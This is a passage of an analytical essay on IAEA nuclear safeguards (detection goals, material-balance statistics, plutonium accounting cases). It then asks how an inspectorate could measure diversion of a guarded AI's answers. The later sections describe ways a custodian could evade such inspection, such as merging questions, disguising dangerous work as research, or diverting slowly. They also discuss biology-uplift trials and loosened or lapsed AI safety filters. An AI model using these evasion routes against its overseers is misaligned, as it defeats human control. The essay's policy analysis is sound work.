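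The episode is also one of the few real tests of the conversion times. Iraq was several months behind schedule when Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Albright thinks it probably would not have had a device before that summer, and perhaps not until the end of the year. That is roughly a year from the order, compared with the one to three months that the IAEA allows for irradiated fuel. Iraq took longer because its weapon design was unfinished and its plants were not all ready, whereas the IAEA assumes that they are. Albright also judged that if Iraq completed the other parts first, it could finish a weapon within a few weeks of obtaining enough highly enriched uranium, so the agency's short estimate was reasonable for the capability Iraq was trying to build.

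The larger programme was entirely outside the accounts. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich its own uranium. It tried at least five methods and spent more than $1 billion. The most advanced method used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes, and its main plant was at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. When the war ended the work, that method had produced only about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium.

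Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991 because the Security Council had given them far greater powers after Iraq's defeat. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large set of documents they obtained that September and October helped immensely. Iraqi officials took most of the documents back by force for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed some during that time.

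Even the strictest timeliness goal could not have exposed this programme sooner, because the goals count time from the diversion of declared material. Iraq had spent most of a decade building plants and training engineers without diverting any. Those years offered a much better chance of early warning than the last few weeks of metalworking, but only to someone with the right to look beyond the declared sites.

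### Looking for what a country has not declared

The IAEA's response began in 1993 with a reform project, Programme 93+2. Inspectors had mostly checked whether a government's declarations were correct, and now they also had to check whether they were complete. The Board approved some new measures in 1995 under the agency's existing powers, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can choose to sign.

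A country with an Additional Protocol in force tells the agency much more, including about its uranium mines, and allows inspectors into more places. Inspectors can combine those visits with satellite images, published information and dust samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. According to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the conclusion covered 74 countries at the end of 2022.

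For countries with the broader conclusion, the IAEA lengthened its detection goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year. The standard goals assume that a secret reprocessing plant may already exist. If the agency has good reason to think that none does, a government would have to build one first, so inspectors would have longer to notice a diversion. Larrimore describes the extension as the only change in forty years to the goals the agency set in the 1970s.

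The longer goal is safe only if somebody notices the preparations. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study estimating that a small, crude reprocessing plant could start work four to six months after construction began. It could produce about 10 kilograms of plutonium metal, more than one SQ, roughly a week later. A government that hid the construction could therefore finish well within the year between inspections. According to Larrimore, the agency assumes that inspectors would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. The agency reviews each broader conclusion every year.

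Countries with large civilian industries had pressed for such a change because they felt the agency inspected them too much. Inspectors can now spend less time recounting fuel in countries where they have found nothing suspicious. But the annual inspection is no longer enough by itself, and a mistake about undeclared activity also makes the inspection of declared fuel less reliable.

The agency has since extended this reasoning to each country's whole nuclear industry, in planning it calls the state-level concept. Its 2014 document gives the example of a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The government might divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor, and separate the resulting plutonium at a hidden site. Inspectors set an objective for detecting each step, so they have several chances to catch the government,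 some of them well before it has any plutonium.

Planning for each country separately invites complaints of favouritism. Under the older criteria, the agency assumed that any country might have the necessary skills and plants, which was often unrealistic but treated all countries alike. The agency says it now uses six factual considerations, such as a country's technical capabilities and the type of agreement it has signed, and that it does not judge the country's intentions. For countries without the broader conclusion, the 2014 document kept the old criteria as the main basis for inspecting declared plants.

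Larrimore asks whether there can be deadlines for detecting undeclared activities. When declared plutonium is removed, the agency can estimate how much work remains to make a weapon, counting from the removal. A secret programme may have no comparable starting date, and inspectors can't schedule monthly visits to sites they don't know about. They have to decide how often to buy satellite images or review a country's file, and Larrimore questions whether there is any technical or legal basis for choosing that interval. He proposes keeping firm time limits for detecting the diversion of plutonium and uranium, while aiming more generally for early warning that a country is developing the ability to make a weapon.

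## How sure must inspectors be, and have the goals been met?

An inspector who arrives on time still has to work out whether any material is missing. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and pumps the liquid through many pipes and tanks, so nobody knows exactly how much plutonium is present. The plant's records almost never match its measurements, even when everyone is honest, so inspectors have to judge whether a gap is too large for measurement error to explain.

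In a 1985 booklet on inspection methods, the IAEA said it planned its accounting checks for a 90–95% probability of detecting a diversion and a false alarm probability below 5%. It thought inspectors could meet those figures for a loss of one significant quantity (SQ) at most plants of the time. At the largest plutonium plants, inspectors fell far short, and they still cannot meet the figures there despite better measurement.

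### Balancing the books

At the yearly stocktaking, the operator of a plant cleans out the equipment and measures everything the plant holds. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the stock in the records and the stock the operator finds:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and sends out 480, including measured waste. It should now hold 120 kilograms according to its records. If the operator finds 117, the MUF is 3 kilograms. Finding 121 would make it −1 kilogram, an apparent gain.

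Random measurement errors produce gains about as often as losses, so the IAEA also adds up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods and looks for a trend. A plant that seems to lose a little every year deserves a closer look, though theft is only one possible reason. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, also list powder stuck in cracks and corners, hard-to-measure scrap, poor estimates and incompetent operators.

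If all the material stays in countable items, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and the IAEA investigates if it isn't. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, a non-zero MUF is normal, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary. Inspectors compare it with its standard deviation, σ, which describes how widely the MUF would scatter around zero through measurement error alone.

The glossary lists the uncertainty, as a percentage of the material, that the agency expects when an operator closes a balance. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plants that make plutonium fuel, 1% for plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for separate stores of waste. The agency set these values in the 1970s based on operating experience.

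### Where the 3.29 comes from

If nobody has taken anything, the MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero. Inspectors want an honest plant to set off the alarm no more than 5% of the time, so they put the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations (1.645σ) above zero. Only 5% of the curve lies beyond that point.

Now assume that the government has removed an amount M. The curve keeps its shape but moves up, so that its centre is at M. If M is exactly 1.645σ, half of the curve is still below the threshold, and inspectors have only an even chance of noticing. To raise that chance to 95%, the centre has to be a further 1.645σ above the threshold. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability is therefore

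M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

If the relative uncertainty is δ and the plant handles an amount A between stocktakings, then σ is roughly δ × A, and the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 × δ × A. The IAEA called this smallest detectable loss the "expected accountancy capability".

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, a 2005 paper by Edwin Lyman, reports Miller's result. With an uncertainty of 1% and one stocktaking a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 30 SQs.

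Dividing 246 by 3.29 gives a σ of about 75 kilograms, so Miller must have assumed that nearly 7,500 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. The Japanese power companies expect less, 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023). At that throughput, the smallest detectable loss would be 217 kilograms, still about 27 SQs.

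On Miller's figures, the alarm would go off at a MUF of 123 kilograms. A government that took that much plutonium, enough for about 15 bombs by the IAEA's reckoning, would have an even chance of not setting it off. If it took only 8 kilograms, one bomb's worth, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing, so an annual balance at such a plant is practically useless for detecting a loss that small.

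To detect 8 kilograms with the intended probabilities, σ would have to be about 2.4 kilograms (8 ÷ 3.29). That is 0.03% of the yearly throughput, roughly a thirtieth of the uncertainty the IAEA expects. The agency doesn't expect that accuracy even from enrichment plants, whose material is uniform and much less radioactive.

### What a lower threshold would buy

One response would be to accept more false alarms. Lyman argued in 2005 that airline passengers had come to tolerate searches they would have resented before the September 11 attacks, and that nuclear operators could likewise tolerate more interruptions if inspectors missed fewer diversions as a result.

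The table shows what different false alarm rates would do at Miller's plant, with σ at 75 kilograms.

| False alarm probability | MUF that sets off the alarm | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 kg | 186 kg | 23% |
| 5% | 123 kg | 246 kg | 6% |
| 1% | 174 kg | 297 kg | 1% |

Even if one in five balances with no diversion set off the alarm, inspectors would reliably detect only losses of 23 SQs or more. Lyman's proposal makes more sense for plants where σ is already close to the required size. At a plant like Rokkasho, it would lead to many more disputes while barely improving protection.

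False alarms can also make detection worse. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman warned in 2014 that operators who hear too many alarms may ignore them or even switch off the equipment. The IAEA has since moved toward accepting fewer false alarms, and its 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm probability. At Miller's plant, that rate would lower the chance of detecting a loss of 246 kilograms from 95% to about 83%.

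The 95% is the chance of an alarm if there has been a diversion. It is easy to misread as the chance of a diversion if there has been an alarm, as in Lyman's statement that a loss would have to exceed 246 kilograms before one could conclude "with 95% certainty" that a diversion had occurred.

Suppose inspectors check 100 material balances a year, and one involves a diversion large enough to detect 95% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they can expect about one true alarm and five false ones. Diversions are presumably rarer than that, in which case nearly all alarms are false.

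For this reason, the IAEA doesn't treat a large MUF as proof of anything. Its 1985 booklet says that discrepancies generally have innocent causes, such as errors in recording or measurement. Inspectors investigate each one, and the agency expects the final rate of false accusations to be far below 5%. This is fair to honest governments, but the result then depends on how quickly the operator helps explain the gap. Inspectors can use the threshold to decide when to start asking questions, but a government with something to hide can delay its answers.

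### How many drums should an inspector measure?

The test so far assumes that the operator reports its figures honestly. A government that diverts plutonium can leave the loss visible in the MUF and hope that it passes for measurement error. Or it can falsify the records by declaring that empty drums are full. The operator's balance then shows no loss, and inspectors will find the gap only if they measure one of the falsified drums.

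Measuring every drum would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. Suppose a store has N drums, the government has emptied d of them, and inspectors measure n. Each empty drum has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d escape is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a probability β of missing every one, they set

(1 − n/N)^d = β

and solve for the sample size:

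n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

Inspectors round the answer up. The formula slightly overstates the sample they need because they never pick the same drum twice, but overstating it is safer than understating it.

If a store holds 100 drums with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a government would have to empty four to obtain one SQ. Inspectors must measure 44 drums to have a 90% chance (β = 0.1) of picking at least one empty drum. A 50% chance requires measuring 16 drums, and a 20% chance only 6. The IAEA commonly uses all three levels, which it calls high, medium and low.

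If each drum held 8 kilograms instead, the government would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 90 of the 100 to have the same 90% chance of finding it. Packing the same material into smaller containers makes a store easier to inspect if inspectors can still check each container quickly.

A government might instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 drums. Every drum would then be short by only 4%, and a quick radiation check that can recognise an empty drum would probably miss the shortage. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, checking many drums quickly for large shortages and measuring a few with greater precision for small ones. The chosen detection level is the chance of selecting a falsified drum, so the real chance of detection is lower if the instrument can miss the shortage.

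Sampling also helps inspectors check the MUF, which a government can manipulate. If the operator exaggerates the amount of plutonium discarded in waste, the recorded stock falls and the gap between recorded and measured stock disappears. IAEA staff call such entries "MUF tuners". False entries are easy to hide in waste because it is hard to measure.

### What happened when plutonium went missing

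Lyman collected several cases in which plants could not account for large amounts of plutonium. None showed that a government had diverted any, but the cases illustrate how long it can take to find an innocent explanation, even at plants run by experienced operators in countries cooperating with inspectors.

The clearest example is the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in Japan. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that unusual amounts of plutonium powder were sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. PNC and the US laboratory at Los Alamos designed a system to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes. The system's measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

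By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. Even if almost all of it was stuck in the equipment, a 15% measurement error on 69 kilograms would be more than one SQ, so the measurements could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. PNC refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, made the discrepancy public later that year.

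PNC then stopped the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure and eight years after the plant opened, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. The explanation seems to have been right, but the IAEA could not have known that in time to meet a one-month goal. Publicity also led PNC to act after the inspectors' requests had failed.

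Scrap from fuel research at Tokai caused another long dispute. Press reports in the 1990s said it contained 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium, and much of the scrap was too impure for instruments to measure well. The error ranged from 10% to 50%, against the 4% that the IAEA considers achievable for scrap. With 150 kilograms and a 10% error, σ is 15 kilograms, and the smallest loss inspectors could detect with 95% probability is about 49 kilograms, or six SQs. The operator agreed in 1998 to a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure. By 2005 Lyman could find no public account of the programme's results.

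The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different kind of gap. Spent fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant with an estimate of its plutonium content, which the plant can measure properly only after dissolving the fuel. The gap between the estimate and the measurement is called the shipper-receiver difference. In January 2003, Japan admitted that these differences had totaled 206 kilograms since Tokai opened in 1977, about 25 SQs and nearly 3% of all the plutonium thought to have passed through the plant.

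A few months later Japan revised the figure to 59 kilograms. It attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and tubes is hard to measure. He is right that the revision should not settle the matter, though physicists can at least calculate the decay if they know the original mixture of isotopes. The discrepancy had built up over a quarter of a century, and the revised figure was still more than seven SQs.

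A shipper-receiver difference is weaker evidence of a loss than a MUF of the same size, because the estimate made at the reactor may have been too high and the missing plutonium may never have existed. But if inspectors routinely accept that explanation, a government could take plutonium before the first measurement and blame the estimate.

Similar problems arose in Europe. In 2002 Euratom, which runs safeguards for the European Union, found an "unacceptable" plutonium MUF at the Cadarache plant in France, but accepted the operator's explanation about two years later. In February 2005 an audit of Britain's Sellafield site reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kilograms. The operator, BNFL, replied that the figure did not mean anyone had removed plutonium, and pointed to the advanced accounting at its THORP reprocessing plant on the same site.

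That defence did not last long. A pipe feeding one of THORP's two accountancy tanks, where staff measured the dissolved fuel, had been leaking for months. The plant's safeguards department noticed an odd shipper-receiver difference in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. By the time staff confirmed the leak a month later, about 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium. The public heard about it on 9 May.

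The safeguards department deserves some credit, because several safety instruments were faulty and its figures were the first sign of trouble. But 190 kilograms is almost 24 SQs, and Euratom was supposed to detect the loss of one within a month. Its inspectors had access to the plant's data and ran their own tests, yet Lyman found no sign that they noticed any sooner. Nobody was trying to conceal the leak, whereas a government stealing plutonium would presumably have falsified the records.

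BNFL afterwards explained that its accounting was not designed to track material as it moved through the plant. Yet in 2001, BNFL and Euratom officials had jointly described a system at THORP that did almost exactly that as "fully operational". Lyman calls the 2001 claim a bluff. The system may have worked on paper without anyone acting on its results, but the difference hardly matters to an outsider relying on it.

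### The goal that disappeared

The IAEA knew that accounting could not detect the diversion of one SQ at every plant, so for a time it also used a weaker target, the accountancy verification goal. Its 1985 booklet defines this as the smallest diversion that accounting alone should detect at a given plant, with the required probability and a low risk of false alarm. Where inspectors could count items, the goal was one SQ. At large plants that handled loose plutonium, the agency based the goal on the 3.29 formula, so the goal could be many times larger than one SQ.

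Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered its standard to suit its safeguards instead of improving the safeguards to meet it. The IAEA, which had adopted the detection goals only as guidelines, answered in the 1985 booklet that falling short of them "should not be seen as a failure of safeguards". Inspectors who plan to detect several significant quantities still have some chance of detecting one.

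This answer is reasonable if the chance of detection is still high enough to deter a government. Suppose the smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability is two SQs. A government that took one SQ would still face a 50% risk of discovery, which might well deter it. But with Miller's figures for Rokkasho, the risk is barely higher than for a government that took nothing, so the same defence doesn't work there.

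The weaker goal later disappeared. Lyman reports that the term was absent from the IAEA's 1991 inspection criteria and its 2001 glossary. He considers two explanations, that the agency wanted to strengthen its standards or that it wanted to hide an embarrassing number. Under the 2022 glossary, inspections at each plant should allow the IAEA to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more during the accounting period. The expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is still 1%, as it was in 1990, although the newer wording sounds stricter.

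Whatever the motive, the change made the system harder for outsiders to judge. An accountancy verification goal of 246 kilograms would have alarmed readers, but governments could have seen from it how little they could learn from the accounts and how much they had to rely on other evidence.

### Faster accounts, seals and cameras

J. E. Lovett was less pessimistic than Miller in his article "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective" (American Physical Society, July 1990). The two main ways to improve on the annual balance are for operators to close the accounts more often and for inspectors to watch the places where plutonium might leave.

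Frequent accounts help because less material passes through the plant between balances. If Miller's 7,500 kilograms pass evenly through the year, about 144 kilograms pass each week. An error of 1% is then 1.4 kilograms, and the smallest detectable loss falls to 4.7 kilograms, which is below one SQ. This assumes that the operator can measure the plutonium still inside the equipment without adding much error.

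A full stocktaking takes about a week, so a plant cannot do one every week. The alternative is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator measures or estimates the contents of tanks and columns while the plant keeps running. The result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

Weekly balances also do much less to catch a slow diversion. A government that takes 8 kilograms over a year removes only about 150 grams a week, far too little for any weekly balance to show. Inspectors can add the 52 results together. If the errors are all independent, many cancel out, and the smallest detectable loss over the year is about 34 kilograms. But if an instrument reads slightly high every week, its errors add up, and in the worst case the smallest detectable loss is again 246 kilograms.

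Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues modelled both improvements for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing* (1981). They calculated the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium over different periods. The accounting figures in the table allow 5% false alarms and assume that inspectors have genuine data as accurate as the operator's.

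| Part of the plant and method | One week* | 30 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical separation, accounting | 97% | 82% | 25% | 20% |
| Store with 9.9 tonnes of plutonium, accounting | 26% | 24% | 17% | 13% |
| Store with 1 tonne of plutonium, accounting | 99% | 90% | 26% | 15% |
| Store with 9.9 tonnes of plutonium, monitored exits | over 95% | 82% | 26% | 19% |

*Ten days for the monitored exits.

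Detection results are good for a quick theft but poor for a slow one. Keeping less plutonium in the store is an easy way to help inspectors. Reducing it from 9.9 tonnes to 1 tonne raises the chance of detecting a one-week diversion from 26% to 99%, because there is less material to measure and so less measurement error. Hakkila and colleagues therefore recommended limiting storage.

The last row is for sensors at the openings in the walls around the store, through which any plutonium removed would have to pass. They would detect a quick removal even when the accounts could not, but would also cause about four false alarms a year.

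Inspectors can combine the two methods. If they work independently, the chance that at least one detects the diversion is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − s),

where a is the chance for accounting and s the chance for surveillance. For the large store over 360 days, that gives 1 − 0.87 × 0.81, or about 30%. For a quick diversion it is over 96%. Hakkila and colleagues use a longer version that also allows for false data and other inspection work, but they warn that nobody can measure all its terms. The same faulty data, for instance, might mislead both systems.

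The IAEA uses seals and cameras to avoid measuring everything again. After inspectors have measured a tank, they can seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they have good reason to think the contents are unchanged. A broken seal is a reason to measure the tank again, though it doesn't prove theft. Cameras serve a similar purpose in places such as spent-fuel pools, where a thief would have to move something large and conspicuous.

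Kuperman and colleagues agree that these methods are useful but point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals or cameras to cover. They conclude that surveillance cannot replace better accounting. The modelling supports this conclusion for slow diversion, but surveillance may work better than accounting for quick removals from a store.

Designers could make plants easier to monitor by planning for inspection from the start. Commercial secrecy is often the obstacle. In 2004 Brazil hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect its technology. It reached an agreement with the agency later that year.

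### Rokkasho, still waiting to start

Rokkasho was supposed to show how well all of these methods could work together. Its safeguards had been in development since the early 1990s, with contributions from several countries, and Lyman thought in 2005 that they should count as the state of the art. But he had seen no claim in any report on the system that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals, and private communications suggested to him that the agency had doubts.

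He also criticized the IAEA for agreeing to share the plant's analytical laboratory with the operator, partly to save money, because this gave the operator more opportunity to tamper with samples. His other criticism concerned the developers' claim that "open and full cooperation" between the agency, Japan and the operator was the most important reason for the system's success. This may well be true, but a government that is diverting plutonium will not cooperate fully, and that is when inspectors most need the system.

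The plant has not yet been tested in commercial operation. It was originally due for completion in 1997. Its owner has postponed that date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again, but the Japanese government said the deadline was unchanged. The plant was still unfinished in September 2026, according to the Japan Times report in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

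According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant's owner expects to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in the financial year 2030. With the standard 1% uncertainty and a single balance for each period, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 20 kilograms in the first period and 105 kilograms in the second.

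A neighbouring plant is due to start turning the plutonium into fuel in the same financial year, using 2 tonnes at first. At the 0.5% uncertainty that the IAEA expects for such plants, inspectors could reliably detect a loss there only if it reached about 33 kilograms, or four SQs. More frequent balances and surveillance should improve all these figures, especially for quick thefts. The improvement will be easiest to measure in Rokkasho's first months, when less plutonium will be passing through the plant than at any later time.

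## What could count as a significant quantity of an AI's answers?

Nuclear inspectors can debate whether 8 kilograms of plutonium is the right threshold because everyone agrees on the unit. An inspectorate for a guarded AI would first have to decide what to count. The AI's answers lack most of the properties that make plutonium easy to account for, even though they are the obvious unit.

### How an answer differs from plutonium

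Diverting an answer leaves no shortfall for inspectors to find. It also cannot be undone, whereas a government can undo a diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium by returning it to the store. And a single answer can be used for any number of weapons in any number of countries, while plutonium in one bomb is not available for another.

How much an answer helps also depends on which answers the team already has. Suppose a team must complete five difficult steps and has a 50% chance at each, so its overall chance is about 3%. An AI's advice raises the chance at any one step to 90%. Advice on the first step alone raises the overall chance to just under 6%. But if the team already has advice on four steps, advice on the fifth raises its overall chance from 33% to 59%. The last answer adds about ten times as much as the first, though it may be no longer or more technical.

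An incomplete set of answers may be useless, somewhat as 7 kilograms of plutonium may be useless without an eighth. But any kilogram of plutonium can be the eighth, while five answers about the first step of a task don't help with the second.

The value of an answer also depends on who receives it. A textbook explanation might save a beginner a month but be no help to an expert, who might get more from a terse remark that the beginner couldn't follow.

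### When one answer is enough

Cryptography has a real example of a very valuable single answer. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers had submitted it to the US standards agency NIST, which was looking for schemes that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Anthropic shared the attack with the scheme's designers in June 2026 and published it in July. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

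The attack depends on a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a many-dimensional grid of points. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, but had left open whether finding one was feasible. Claude found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no harm.

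A cryptographer who knew the earlier proof needed little more than the symmetry. The recipient can also check the attack easily, by choosing a key and seeing whether the program recovers it. A chemist or biologist with a promising answer still has to make it work in the laboratory.

Even knowing that an attack exists can help. Anthropic also asked Claude to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In its first attempts, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find. After a few short messages telling it to keep looking for original ideas, it found a better attack within days.

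Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

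The dates contain no mathematics, but they might help a rival judge how hard the weaknesses are to find. The companies had to reveal a little, because they could hardly have urged everyone to replace the affected systems without admitting that something was wrong with them. An inspectorate would struggle to set an amount of such findings that a custodian could safely divert, because a single finding might be enough to do harm.

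### Counting answers

The simplest unit is the number of answers the AI gives in restricted subjects such as virology or toxicology. A classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, would label each exchange. The custodian and the inspectors could then compare totals from the same log, much as nuclear operators and inspectors compare counts of fuel assemblies. This would take few resources, and they could settle most disputes by reading the exchanges in question.

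The total depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were stopping harmless work. An inspectorate counting blocked exchanges would have seen its total fall to about a seventh with no change in what people were asking.

No line will cleanly separate medicine from weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. The company also warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A custodian could do this especially easily because it names its own projects.

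Large totals can also mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. The lapse was serious, but the total doesn't show how many of the chats were about biology or whether anyone learned something dangerous. A custodian could also lower the total by combining ten questions into one.

### Measuring what the recipient learns

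Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring the information a person gains about a forbidden question. They compare the probability that the person gives to the correct answer before and after using the AI. With logarithms to base 2, the gain in bits is

information gained = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before).

Each doubling of the probability that the recipient gives the right answer is worth one bit. For a three-digit padlock with 1,000 possible combinations, a stranger gives the right one a probability of 0.001. Learning the first digit raises this to 0.01, a gain of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and learning the other two brings the total to about 10 bits. Hearing the first digit again adds nothing, and the padlock's owner gains nothing from any of the digits because they already know the combination. This unit therefore handles repetition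 and prior knowledge well.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the plain formula gives the same value to a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.009 as to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although only the second leaves the person fairly sure of the answer. They therefore multiply the gain by the final probability.

| Probability before | Probability after | Plain gain | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
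| 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 bits | 2.85 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.58 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.58 bits | 1.43 bits |

With the correction, inspectors who simply added up a custodian's gains would undercount slow diversion. A custodian who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step gains 2.85 weighted bits, but if it stops at 0.3 on the way, the two gains add up to only about 1.9. To avoid this, inspectors would have to calculate every total from what the custodian knew at the start of the period.

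Bits are a natural unit for Scientist AI because its predictor already answers in probabilities. If the custodian's chemists think a true statement is 10% likely and the predictor puts it at 90%, they gain 3.17 bits by accepting its figure. Inspectors can read the predictor's 90% in the log, but the log doesn't record the chemists' 10%. Glukhov and colleagues use a second language model to stand in for the recipient. If that model knows less than the real chemists, the estimate of what they learned will be too high.

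The inspectorate would also need a list of forbidden questions with their correct answers, which would itself be dangerous. The list could not cover weapons that nobody has invented yet.

Bits also don't measure the consequences of an answer. A cryptographer who thought there was a 1% chance that HAWK had a usable symmetry would gain 6.6 bits from a reliable "yes", the same as from learning two digits of the padlock. Nor do bits measure how much work an answer saves. The symmetry was implicit in HAWK's published design, so a perfect mathematician would have learned nothing from the AI, but it saved everyone else a great deal of work.

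### Measuring uplift

Uplift is closer to what an inspectorate cares about, because it is how much using the AI increases someone's chance or speed of success. Researchers can measure it by giving the AI to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves' results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

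Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, although that difference could have been chance. It also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

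People in the AI group each sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the trial. Those who used the AI more were not measurably better at growing cells, which is further evidence against defining a significant quantity by the number of answers.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of noticing if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The IAEA's 1985 target for detecting a diversion was 90–95%. The 3.29 from the plutonium calculation gives an idea of what a comparable trial would need. To have a 95% chance of noticing a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 5% false alarms, each group would need about

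3.29² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 440 people.

That means finding nearly 900 novices and a laboratory for eight weeks, and the result would soon be out of date. Two of the companies released new models while the actual trial was still running.

### Newer models and expert users

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The 2025 models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer specialised tools make fewer such mistakes. Novices also had trouble recognising a bad answer or knowing what to ask next, both of which would be easier for a custodian's own scientists.

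Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes a test with more expert users. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Only some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the AI. The test had no comparison group working without AI, so it couldn't check that opinion, but it suggests that a good scientist can use these models to work well outside their own field.

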